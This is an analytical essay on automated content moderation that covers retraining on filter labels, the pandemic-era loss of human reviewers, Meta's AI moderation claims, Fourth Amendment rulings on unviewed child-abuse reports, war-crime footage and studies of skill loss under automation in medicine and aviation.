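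If the 77% figure describes human decisions, it also weakens the case for relying on reviewers. Most of the Arabic moderators were Moroccan, and they struggled with dialects from other countries and sometimes used Google Translate. Checking the removed posts would have helped only if the reviewers understood them.

### Retraining on incomplete labels

Engineers use reviewers' decisions to train the next filter as well as to judge the current one. In *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), YouTube said that human review was necessary for training its systems, and that each quarter its reviewers cleared millions of videos that software had flagged. Engineers can use each of those mistakes to train the next filter. When a filter removes a video without review, they learn of a mistake only if someone appeals.

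If engineers also train the next filter on the old one's removals, they can make its mistakes worse. Suppose 100 of the example's 300 wrongly removed items are videos that witnesses filmed in a war, and reviewers cleared another 200 similar videos that scored lower. The training data then contain 100 such videos marked violating and 200 marked harmless, so the new filter may score these videos slightly higher than the old one did. If that pushes another 100 of them over the removal threshold in the next million items, the next round of training data will contain 200 marked violating and only 100 marked harmless, even though no person ever decided that these videos broke the rules.

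Training only on the queue avoids copying those labels, but the new filter has no examples of the cases that the old one removed with confidence. If the old filter made a mistake only in those cases, the new one may repeat it. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that engineers can't rely on the filter's own confidence to find such mistakes, because nobody can check how accurate it is on cases without labels.

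Mistakes can also spread between companies. In 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube introduced a shared database of "terrorist" images, which smaller companies also use. EFF and two groups that work with video evidence, Syrian Archive and Witness, warned in a joint publication that a single database used so widely would multiply errors. If every company removes matches automatically, one wrong entry could take the same footage off many sites without any of their reviewers seeing it.

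No platform seems to have published measurements of how often retraining makes errors worse, so the rate is unknown. Meta trains its filter on appeal decisions, which should help because they cover some of the filter's wrongful removals. This will help least with content whose owners rarely appeal. A language model that applies a written rule may also depend less on past removals than an older classifier does.

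### When reviewers went home in 2020

The nearest thing to an experiment came in the spring of 2020, when platforms sent reviewers home because of the pandemic and relied more on software. YouTube had to either remove less or let its systems remove more without review, and it chose the second.

YouTube removed 11.4 million videos between April and June, more than twice as many as in the previous quarter, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). Appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000, and YouTube reinstated 161,000 videos, about four times as many as before, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%.

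The 161,000 reinstated videos are about 1.4% of removals, roughly twice the previous quarter's rate. The true error rate was probably higher, because users appealed fewer than 3% of removals. It was probably well below 50%, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal. A much narrower estimate isn't possible from the published figures.

Much of the increase in mistakes was deliberate. YouTube said it had accepted lower accuracy on violent extremism and child safety, and removals in those areas more than tripled. In signal detection terms, it lowered its criterion, which would have produced more wrongful removals even with unchanged sensitivity. It also added staff to handle appeals. It mostly stopped issuing strikes, which are penalties against an account, for videos removed without review, so some users had less reason to appeal. The episode shows how many mistakes an unchecked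 filter can make when a company sets it to remove more, but it doesn't isolate the effect of losing reviewers.

At Facebook, enforcement fell in some of the most serious categories. These are the numbers of items it acted on, as reported by Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020):

| Category | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
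|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Facebook | 1.7 million | 911,000 |
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Facebook | 8.6 million | 9.5 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | about 1 million | 479,000 |

In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, Rosen (2020), Facebook's vice-president for integrity, blamed the declines on having fewer reviewers. He said the company relied heavily on human reviewers for these categories, partly to improve the software that finds copies of banned material. Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* shows that both Instagram figures returned to their earlier levels between July and September. Some reviewers had come back by then, which fits Rosen's explanation.

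Other changes make the comparison less clear. Facebook's enforcement against self-harm content had already been falling from 5 million items in the last quarter of 2019, and most of that drop came before reviewers went home. Facebook also says it prioritised the most harmful content, so the number of items it acted on may have fallen more than its protection of users did. Enforcement against hate speech rose from 9.6 million items to 22.5 million as the company extended its automation to more languages.

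That quarter, Facebook also lost the ability to calculate how common violent and graphic content was. It acted on 15.1 million such items, down from 25.4 million, but nobody outside the company could tell whether users were posting fewer of them or Facebook was missing more.

Appeals fell to almost nothing because Facebook couldn't always offer them. Yet it restored 533,000 posts it had removed under its terrorism rules, about 6% of the 8.7 million it acted on that quarter, and recorded them all as restored without an appeal. Some of these restorations may have followed informal complaints, since Rosen says users could still tell the company they disagreed and that it reviewed many of those cases. An outsider who judged the terrorism filter by successful appeals would have concluded that it made no mistakes.

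### Meta's comparison with human reviewers

Six years later, Meta claims that its AI makes 13% fewer mistakes and finds 10% more violations than people do. These figures are averages from Meta's own tests. Meta called them its latest results in November 2026, though The Decoder had reported both months earlier.

The effect on users depends on what Meta counts as a mistake. The reviewer in the earlier example caught 2,100 violations, missed 400 and took down 1,200 harmless items. A system that found 10% more violations and made 13% fewer mistakes would catch 2,310 and miss 190. If "mistakes" means only wrongful removals, the system would take down 1,044 harmless items. If the term also covers missed violations, the system would take down about 1,202, slightly more than the reviewer did.

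Meta has published stronger results for particular rules. It says its AI caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and cut user reports of high-profile impersonation by 80%. The drop in reports reflects only impersonators whom users noticed, and it doesn't show whether the system also removed genuine accounts. Neither result concerns extreme content.

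Testing a model against Meta's most experienced reviewers is sensible, and it could show that the model agrees with experts more often than ordinary reviewers do. But if the experts' answers are the ground truth, the test will mark the model wrong whenever it disagrees with them, even when the experts are mistaken. The test also needs people who can still judge the hardest cases in every language. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the Guardian as reporting that some of Meta's teams have lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Harrison Dupré reads the same Guardian article as saying that some teams are down to two-thirds or half of their former size, which would be a smaller cut.

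Meta could reply that it doesn't need many experts. If three experts each labelled 2,000 items at 400 a day, they would finish a gold set in five days. Doing the same in 80 languages, roughly the number Meta's older systems covered, would take about 1,200 working days, or a year's work for around five people. A company of Meta's size could easily afford this. Meta says its experts will continue to train and evaluate its models, and that it plans to strengthen its specialist team.

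This is a good answer on cost, but a gold set's usefulness depends on the items in it. If Meta drew them from the review queue, it would learn how the model handles cases that were difficult for the old filter, but little about the ones the filter removed with confidence. Even a set that included removed items might contain too few extreme ones. Cronin and Vickers describe a study which reported that a cervical cancer test caught 100% of cases. That figure would have dropped to 70% if doctors had found one missed case. A model's measured performance on child abuse or credible threats in a less common language could depend just as heavily on one or two items, and on whether Meta still employs someone who can judge them.

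## What do reviewers learn from extreme material that a label does not record?

Meta's tests compare decisions, such as whether a model and an expert would both remove a post. But a reviewer can learn things from a post that the decision doesn't record. Suppose an adult writes to a twelve-year-old, "Meet me on the ghost app." The reviewer labels the message as grooming, which means winning a child's trust to abuse them. The label doesn't record that "ghost app" probably means Snapchat, whose logo is a ghost, or that the adult wants to move the conversation to another service. According to The Star, moderators described this phrase to Bloomberg, and one said that predators put Xs between the letters once a platform starts catching the phrase.

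Reviewers learn how abusers work, including their code words, their ways of approaching victims and the signs that one person runs several accounts. They also find clues to where a child is. Since 2017 Europol, the EU's police agency, has asked the public to identify objects cropped from abuse images, such as a shopping bag, because a product sold in only one country can narrow the search.

The standard labels for abuse images leave nearly all of this out. Technology companies share four codes, which record whether the child has reached puberty and whether the image shows a sex act or sexual posing. In the appeals court opinion *United States v. Brillhart*, Newsom (2026) explains that B1, for example, means a pubescent child in a sex act. Two images can have the same code even if one is thirty years old and the other shows a child who is still being abused.

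A label can also hide a change in the kind of abuse. In the early 2020s, child-protection groups noticed that people who blackmailed children with sexual images were increasingly targeting teenage boys and demanding money. Earlier blackmailers had more often targeted girls and demanded more images. A platform might label both as sexual extortion of a minor, but a reviewer who read the messages would notice the requests for gift cards and the same script sent to many boys. Platforms need to know this because the two kinds of extortion require different warnings for different groups of children.

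### From an odd phrase to a new rule

When this process works, a reviewer reports something odd to a specialist, who looks for similar cases. If the specialist finds enough, someone writes a definition, reviewers label examples, and engineers train a classifier or change a language model's instructions. If a child may be in danger, the company also reports the case to the authorities.

A Nigerian moderator whom The Star calls Peter reported slurs that his company's AI had missed. The system eventually began to detect some of them, including a derogatory Hausa term for marginalised groups. Peter took this as a sign that the company would soon no longer need him.

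Shulruff and Menking (2026), in *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, interviewed 47 current and former trust-and-safety staff, who write and enforce platforms' rules. One described watching for new slurs and new kinds of problem so that the company's models would handle them well. Another recalled realising that leaving up a post about women driving in Saudi Arabia might get the woman who posted it killed. The post might break no rule, so a classifier trained to find violations might not flag it.

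These interviews show that staff can pass on what they notice, but not how often it leads to a new rule. Most of the people interviewed were current or former managers or directors, and they were describing the value of their own profession. There seem to be no published counts of rules that began with a reviewer's observation. Many front-line reviewers may have little chance to report what they notice. A former moderator at a Meta contractor told Bloomberg that he had to meet a daily quota even when the AI's mistakes brought him extra appeals, which leaves little time to write up an odd phrase.

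Automatic removal can prevent reviewers from learning new warning signs. Suppose abusers begin posting a known abuse image with a new code word in the caption. The filter recognises the image and correctly removes every post, but no reviewer reads the captions or learns the word. The abusers could then advertise with the word alone, and the filter would let those posts through.

Reviewers may also see too few cases to recognise a pattern. If 20 of the 500 extreme items in the earlier example involve the same new trick, people who check everything the filter flags will see nearly all of them, while people who see only the review queue will see about one, which may look like an isolated case. A new trick might be harder for the filter to classify, so a few more could reach the queue. The company may have kept the removed items, but nobody will search them for a trick they don't know about.

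### Child-abuse reports that nobody has viewed

American companies don't have to search for child sexual abuse material, but they must report what they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes reports to the police. When software matches an upload with a known image or video, a company can report it without anyone viewing it.

In 2020 Google sent 19 such reports about a man named Stephen Johnson. They contained his email address and account information, the names of about 220 files, the flagged videos and a note that no Google employee had viewed them, according to the court opinion in *United States v. Johnson* on FindLaw. NCMEC's computers checked and forwarded the reports without human involvement. A police detective then opened three or four of the videos.

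It matters who looks first because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires police to get a warrant before a search. They don't need one to repeat a search that a private person has already made, as long as they find nothing significant that the private search had not revealed. In the leading case, employees of a freight company opened a damaged package and found white powder, and the Supreme Court ruled that a federal agent could then look at it without a warrant.

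In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that a software match did not justify opening a man's email attachments without a warrant. Google had reported four images that the man, named Wilson, had attached to emails. An officer in San Diego opened them and described them in applications to search Wilson's email account and home. Google's employees had previously viewed what the software judged to be the same images, but nobody had opened Wilson's attachments before the officer did. The officer therefore learned "new, critical information" by looking, according to the summary in Justia's *United States v. Wilson* (2021). Wilson's lawyer made a similar point in Bloomberg Law's *Google-Flagged Child Porn Case Shows Court Split on Privacy* (2021), saying that a picture conveys far more than a software match. The court also found that the government had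 not proved the images were exact duplicates, and it threw out the conviction.

Other federal appeals courts disagree with each other. The Second and Fourth Circuits also require a warrant, while the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh don't if the file exactly matches one that a person has viewed. The Eleventh Circuit reasons that the computer merely saves one employee from confirming what another has already decided, a view *CA11* (2026) quotes at length. The courts that require a warrant compare a file to a sealed envelope, whose contents nobody can know for certain until someone opens it. They add that looking at one person's copy of an image doesn't remove another person's right to privacy in theirs.

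The US Supreme Court could settle the question. In January 2026, Wisconsin's highest court sided with the police in a case about a file that Snapchat reported (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *In eagerly awaited decision SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope*, 2026). The defendant asked the US Supreme Court to take the case in April (U.S. Supreme Court, *Gasper v. Wisconsin*, 2026). The Seventh Circuit reasoned differently, allowing a warrantless search because the user had accepted terms of service that let the company review and disclose files. Fidell, Hardwicke and colleagues argue in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) that this reasoning conflicts with a Supreme Court decision from the same year, which held that people don't give up their privacy rights by using a phone in ordinary ways.

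The argument for treating a match as a human viewing is strongest for exact copies, as in the Eleventh Circuit's case. The software that flagged Johnson's videos also detects edited copies and partial matches. The D.C. Circuit upheld his conviction in 2026 but did not decide whether an inexact match can count as a private search. It said it knew of no court that had accepted one.

If a classifier flags a new image, police have an even weaker argument, because the image may not have been viewed by anyone at the company. New images are also the ones most likely to show a child who is still in danger. According to Newsom, a Google employee reviews a suspicious file that matches nothing on the company's list. A company that gave this job to a model could slow down the police in the cases where speed matters most.

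So far, courts have rarely excluded the evidence. The advocacy group Independent Women acknowledges in *What Google Finds the Government Sees* (2026) that the Second Circuit allowed it because officers had acted in good faith, and that the Fourth didn't exclude it either. *Fourth Circuit Holds Cloud File Search Needs Warrant, Widening Circuit Split* (2026) reports that the defendant in the Fourth Circuit case confessed months after a detective's first look.

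Delay is probably a more common problem. Getting a warrant can take days or weeks, and automated reports often lack the information police need for one, according to Guardian reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Using AI to detect and report child abuse material*. A company can often avoid this delay by having an employee open the file. NCMEC's reporting form lets companies mark which files they have reviewed, as Techdirt explains. This benefit of human review depends on American law and would largely disappear for exact copies if the Supreme Court agreed with the Eleventh Circuit.

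Newsom notes that Google sends NCMEC the file, its hash and its category, whether an employee reviewed the file or software matched it automatically. The employee may add nothing else to the report. If the employee recognises a school badge in the picture, none of these fields records that. An investigator can find the badge only by opening the file.

A Wisconsin case shows how much other information can help. Microsoft and Google reported images that software had matched with known abuse material, and police traced them to Peter Braun's home. An agent viewed the images without a warrant, then got a warrant to search the house. The government accepted that a report from NCMEC would not by itself justify searching a home, according to the opinion in LAW.co's *United States v. Peter J. Braun* (2026). But the Seventh Circuit found enough evidence to support the warrant even without the agent's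 descriptions of the images. One file's name suggested that a woman was abusing her son, and in 2015 Braun's own son had told a teacher he had seen Braun talking online with very young girls.

Braun's case also shows why a copy of an old image can be worth investigating. The copy can lead police to someone who is abusing another child, even if it reveals nothing new about the child in the picture. Prosecutors charged Braun with producing abuse images. A company reviewer might have added little here, because the most useful information came from a file name and an old police report.

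### What NCMEC says about the reports

NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025 and says it escalated more than 53,000 of them, about one in 400, because they were urgent or involved a child in imminent danger. It found these through companies' notices, internal alerts and manual review of chats and files. People at NCMEC therefore still read some of the material that companies report automatically, though they can't read every report closely.

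According to The Washington Times (2026), Discord, a chat service, had reported images of adults and of animal abuse as child exploitation, and had often left out locations or account information. NCMEC said that Discord was sending fewer irrelevant reports in 2026. A reviewer would probably have caught many of the irrelevant images, but Discord could perhaps fix the missing account information by changing the software that fills in its reports.

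Police may not investigate a report that lacks detail. NCMEC separates referrals, which generally contain enough detail for police to act on, from informational reports. Most jurisdictions don't routinely investigate informational reports, according to *Understanding differences in NCMEC's data*, from the Global Platform for Child Exploitation Policy. NCMEC's figures don't compare reports that a company employee had viewed with those that nobody had, so it is unclear how much reports would improve if employees viewed more of them.

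### War footage

The label "graphic violence" may be accurate for a video of a killing, but it omits details that investigators need, including the voices, uniforms and buildings in the video and who posted it and when. Some videos that companies remove as graphic violence or terrorism are evidence of war crimes. In 2017 the International Criminal Court relied partly on videos posted on social media when it issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander accused of involvement in 33 killings. Since 2024, American law has required companies to keep the contents of a child-abuse report for a year, but there seems to be no similar general rule for videos removed as graphic violence or terrorism.

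In *Video Unavailable* (2020), Human Rights Watch checked 5,396 social media posts that it had cited as evidence in its reports since 2007 and found that 619 of them, or 11%, were gone. According to the same report, the Syrian Archive could no longer find about 21% of the nearly 1.75 million YouTube videos and nearly 12% of the million tweets it had catalogued.

Owners may have deleted some of those posts themselves, so the figures may overstate how many the platforms removed. The figures also miss every video that a filter blocked before anyone could save it. In a 2023 test, the BBC used new accounts to upload four videos of attacks on civilians in Ukraine to Instagram and YouTube. Instagram removed three within a minute, and YouTube removed the same three after about ten minutes. The BBC appealed, arguing that the videos contained evidence of war crimes, and lost. The test was tiny, but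 it shows how little time an archive might have to make a copy.

Several groups now try to save such footage first. Mnemonic, the organisation behind the Syrian Archive, also runs archives for Yemen, Sudan and Ukraine. The Berkeley Protocol, which the UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley introduced in 2020, explains how to collect online material so that a court can trust it. In 2023 Meta's Oversight Board, an independent panel that reviews some of the company's decisions, urged it to preserve evidence of atrocities and share it with the authorities. Meta later told the board that it had a consistent approach to keeping such evidence. If no person checks removed videos for possible evidence, Meta would have to keep them all or trust software to choose.

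### What software notices that people miss

Software can also find tactics that people have missed. Meta says an AI tool that looks for people who trick others into giving away their log-in details stops 5,000 scam attempts a day. In another test, an AI system detected a fake sporting goods shop from its use of a real logo, its unusually low prices and its suspicious web address.

Most reviewers see only what a filter or a user sends them, so they could not have caught a scam that neither had flagged. The 5,000 attempts may show only that the tool checks more posts than people do, not that it is better at recognizing scams. Users benefit either way, provided the tool doesn't stop many genuine messages. Meta gives no figure for those. Scams are also easier to study than many kinds of extreme abuse, because scammers send the same message to thousands of people.

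Meta also says its new systems cover the languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. These figures are in different units. Eighty widely spoken languages would already cover most people online, so the main gain may be for speakers of smaller languages.

An AI moderation tool can cover a language and still judge it poorly. A TikTok moderator who reviews Dutch videos told Bloomberg in 2025 that AI couldn't handle the different dialects of Flemish, and a moderator in Kazakhstan said its suggestions were wrong about 80% of the time. These are personal estimates about older tools. Human moderators struggle with dialects too, as Facebook's Moroccan moderators did with Arabic from other countries. If a company has no reviewers for a language, even a mediocre model may find abuse that would otherwise stay up.

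In October 2026 Meta announced more ambitious tools for finding child exploitation. It now uses AI to detect harmless-looking ads that lead people to abuse material elsewhere (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Meta Deploys AI to Catch Facebook Ads Linked to Child Exploitation*). The Ukrainian news report *Meta запустила ШІ інструменти для виявлення прихованих матеріалів про сексуальне насильство* (Сизов, 2026) explains that the company checks where an ad leads as well as what it contains. Meta also has an AI agent that searches its defences for weaknesses abusers could exploit, which the company says could help it find new methods of abuse before they spread. If the agent works, Meta would no longer have to wait for a reviewer to notice a new method after abusers have used it.

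Some of what these systems find is easy to pass on to people. An agent can describe a weakness, and a person can check whether it is real. A model that follows an ad to a website can give investigators the address. But a classifier that detects grooming may produce only a score, so its engineers can know that it works without knowing which new phrase it has learned to recognise. A language model can explain its decision, but the explanation may leave out what actually led to the decision.

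"The model will only return what you ask of it," Vaishnavi J, who founded a trust-and-safety advisory firm, said in CJR's *The New Digg's Plan to Use AI for Community Moderation* (2025). She supports automatic removal of child sexual abuse material because it spares people from seeing such material, and she thinks people are especially good at anticipating new threats and finding evidence offline. But people have a harder time anticipating new threats if they learn nothing from the material that software removes.

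Besides a decision and a confidence score, a company could ask its model to group removed items by shared phrases, links or scripts, and reviewers could read a written summary without seeing the images. There seem to be no published tests of how much such summaries would miss. The summaries might have revealed the shift in sexual extortion early, because the demands for money were in the messages. They would probably be less useful for details such as a shopping bag in the background of a photograph, which the model might not mention.

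## Do reviewers lose the skill when the filter does the work?

Extreme items give reviewers practice as well as information. If a filter takes over most of them, the remaining reviewers may get worse at judging the ones it can't handle. Engineers noticed this problem in factories and cockpits long before social media existed. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a process takes away the routine work that prepares an operator for emergencies. An operator who has spent years watching a computer run a chemical plant may have become inexperienced again. That operator has to take over only when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

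Bainbridge applied the argument to knowledge as well as manual control. People remember best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Classroom lessons are a poor substitute. The most reliable automated systems may therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

Unlike plant operators, moderators could never take over the whole job. If TikTok's filters failed, the company would need about 1.4 million reviewers, each checking 400 uploads a day, to cover the 37 billion uploaded in a quarter. Reviewers need their skill for the smaller tasks of ruling on doubtful cases that the filter sends them, labeling the gold set and deciding appeals. They may also be the first to notice that the filter has begun to fail.

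### Three reasons for the same mistake

Suppose a reviewer clears a message in which an adult is grooming a child. The reviewer may have seen so few of these messages in the past year that they no longer recognise one. Perhaps they would have recognised it unaided, but they saw that a model had rated it harmless and went along with the rating. Or they may understand grooming well but not know that abusers adopted a new code word last month.

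Reviewers may miss messages because they have lost the skill, because they defer to the machine, or because they have lost track of the situation, and each problem needs a different remedy. A company could tell them apart by giving the reviewer messages similar to the missed ones, without the model's rating. If the reviewer catches them, the problem was deference, and hiding the rating until the reviewer has decided may solve it. If not, the company could explain the current code words and test again. A reviewer who still misses the messages probably needs practice.

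Researchers have documented deference well. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that people with an unreliable decision aid tend to miss what it misses and accept its bad advice. Experts did this too, and training had not prevented it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of medical AI, reports that doctors' accuracy fell sharply when the AI was wrong, and that wrong advice misled even doctors with training in AI. These findings apply to the review queue if reviewers can see the model's rating, but not to the removed pile.

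Losing track matters most when a situation changes quickly. Bainbridge describes operators who came into the control room up to half an hour early to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A post doesn't change while a moderator reads it, so moderators have more time to catch up. But the code words they need to learn may be in posts the filter has removed.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

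The closest evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals judge endoscopists partly by the share of patients in whom they find at least one adenoma. AI tools can now mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. After that, endoscopists did some examinations with the tool and some without, depending on the date. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with those from the three months after.

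Endoscopists found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. Allowing for chance, the true drop could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The 19 endoscopists had almost 28 years' experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said the heavier workload might explain the drop. Osmani also doubted that such experienced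 doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might have changed their habits instead. The drop was largest at the centres that had started with the highest detection rates, perhaps partly because those centres had been having an unusually good few months.

The results with AI give Osmani's first explanation some support. Endoscopists using the tool found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, slightly fewer than they had found unaided before it was introduced, though that difference could be chance. A heavier workload could have lowered detection both with and without AI. The same pattern could also appear if endoscopists' attention had declined more than the tool could make up for.

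A change in attention would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues cite one experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when they had AI help, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they only expected AI help. Lack of practice is a less natural explanation for the Polish result, because the endoscopists in that study still did 47% of their examinations without AI. Reviewers would get much less practice if their filter removed 94% of extreme items, as in the example of a million items.

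The Polish endoscopists also found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination as before. If moderation works the same way, reviewers who are out of practice might miss milder violations first. But the comparison is based on only about 90 advanced adenomas across the two periods. Some severe posts, such as quietly worded threats, are also hard to recognise.

### Does the effect last?

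Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested how endoscopists perform after AI is taken away. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies in three stages, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the endoscopists found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

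| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced endoscopists found more polyps while using the AI. After adjusting for which endoscopist did each examination, the researchers found almost no difference between this group's first and last stages. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may have been temporary. When their unaided work was measured, the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped.

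The Norwegian study doesn't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced group, the range of plausible results includes a drop from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. These endoscopists found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have paid it little attention. If so, it is unlikely to have changed how they worked. Some of the less experienced endoscopists did fewer than 30 examinations in the last stage.

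A three-year Japanese study of 53 endoscopists found no decline either. In examinations without AI, those who started with high detection rates kept improving and the others stayed about the same, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). But people can improve for other reasons over three years, which might hide some loss of skill.

A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), raises a different concern, that AI may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. Endoscopists found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the group without AI, along with more large adenomas. But the researchers did not assign patients at random, so the group without AI may have had more cancer to begin with.

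### Which skills fade fastest?

Airline pilots have worked with automation for longer than endoscopists, and their experience suggests that some skills last much better than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation switched off (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*). The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand and scan its instruments well, even if they said they rarely practised. Werfelman (2015) reports in *Use It or Lose It* that they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display.

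The researchers did not test these pilots before they began flying automated aircraft, so the results can't show how much skill each had lost. Hand-flying skill may also be less durable than the results suggest. Gan and Gan describe a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots in which recent practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total flying experience was.

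A 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur, Bennett and colleagues combined studies that trained people in a task and retested them after a period without practice. After more than a year, the average loss was about 1.4 standard deviations, enough to put a typical person below roughly 92% of people who had just finished training. Physical skills lasted better than cognitive ones, and people lost more on tasks that required accuracy. Gan and Gan also cite a 2020 review which found that retention depends on how thorough the original training was, so a moderator with ten years' experience may lose skill more slowly than a recent trainee.

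Moderation is mostly a cognitive task that requires accuracy, so it resembles the skills that fade quickly. But when a filter takes over extreme content, reviewers still read posts closely and apply written rules all day, which should maintain much of what they know. They are more likely to lose the skills they use only on extreme content, such as telling whether a torture video is staged or whether a person in a sexual image is under 18.

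### People who never learned the skill

Bainbridge worried that the first people to monitor automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual work, and that later generations would not have those skills. Moderation companies could face the same problem when their experienced reviewers leave. A new reviewer who sees twelve extreme items a day will have seen about 240 after a month of 20 working days, while one who sees one a day would need a year to see as many.

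Seeing more items helps only if reviewers learn from them. An endoscopist gets laboratory results for the growths they remove, but a moderator often never hears whether a decision was right. If feedback is poor, a company may lose less than it fears by showing reviewers fewer extreme items, and good training with a small number of them could teach reviewers more than months in the queue.

Studies of people learning with AI have had mixed results. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those who had trained without it. The study included only six endoscopists, so one or two talented trainees could account for the difference.

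In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without access to an AI assistant. On a test afterwards, those with the assistant scored 50% on average and those without it scored 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations tended to learn more than those who let it do the work. As Gan and Gan note, this is evidence about forming a skill and doesn't show how fast people lose one.

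A colonoscopy tool draws a box around a suspected growth, so the trainee can see it and learn what one looks like. A moderation filter removes the post before a new reviewer sees it, which makes it more like an assistant that does the whole task without explaining anything. The encouraging results from colonoscopy may therefore not carry over to the posts a filter removes.

None of these studies tested content moderators, and the moderator studies described earlier did not track the same people's accuracy before and after a filter took over their work. The studies from medicine and aviation show that unaided performance can weaken under automation, but not how much skill a moderator would lose or how soon.

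### Why a better filter may leave weaker reviewers

Even a company that expects its reviewers to lose skill may decide that preventing the loss isn't worthwhile. Li Gan, an economist, and Eric Gan, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, built a mathematical model of this decision. In their model, an organisation uses both people and an automated checker to find errors, and the checker sometimes stops working.

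The model uses d′, the measure of sensitivity introduced earlier. It assumes that people and the checker contribute independent evidence, so their contributions to the square of d′ add up:

d′² = baseline + human skill + checker

Gan and Gan set the baseline, which is what people can tell without special training, at 0.25. They also assume that the organisation flags 5% of error-free items. Together, these numbers determine what share of errors the organisation detects.

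Suppose human skill is 0.48 and the checker contributes 2.25. The total is 2.98, and the organisation detects about 53% of errors. One more unit of human skill would raise this to 64%. If a much better checker contributed 16, the organisation would detect 99.3% of errors, and the extra unit of skill would raise this to only 99.5%. But if that checker stopped working, the extra unit would raise detection from 21.5% to 37%.

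Skill fades by 15% in each period unless the organisation pays for training or practice. Practice is expensive because people do work that software could do faster. The organisation decides how much to invest by weighing these costs against the harm from the errors it expects to miss. With a better checker, an extra unit of skill prevents fewer errors on most days, so the organisation invests less.

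Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that differ only in how good their checkers are. In each case, the checker has worked for a long time and then fails:

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Detection while it works | Detection when it first fails | Detection ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
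| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker gives its staff no routine practice. When the checker fails, they detect 21.5% of errors, not much more than the 12.6% that people without special training would detect. They regain most of their lost ability within ten periods because the organisation starts rebuilding their skill at once. It could also accept more false alarms for a while. Wrongly flagging 20% of sound items instead of 5% would raise initial detection to 50.6%.

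These results are simulated, and Gan and Gan chose the numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from a real workplace. The organisations in the table foresee the loss of skill and bear all the harm from missed errors. A platform bears only part of that harm, because much of it falls on users and on the victims in the images. In the simulation, an organisation that uses the intermediate checker and bears 30% of the harm detects only 23% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50% if it bears all the harm.

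The model's main result can fail when an organisation sets its limit on false alarms below about 2.3%, because a better checker can then sometimes make human skill more valuable. Moderation filters may well be that strict, as the one in the earlier example wrongly removes only 0.03% of harmless items. But the result still holds if the checker can detect at least half of errors without skilled people, and the example's filter removes 94% of extreme items on its own.

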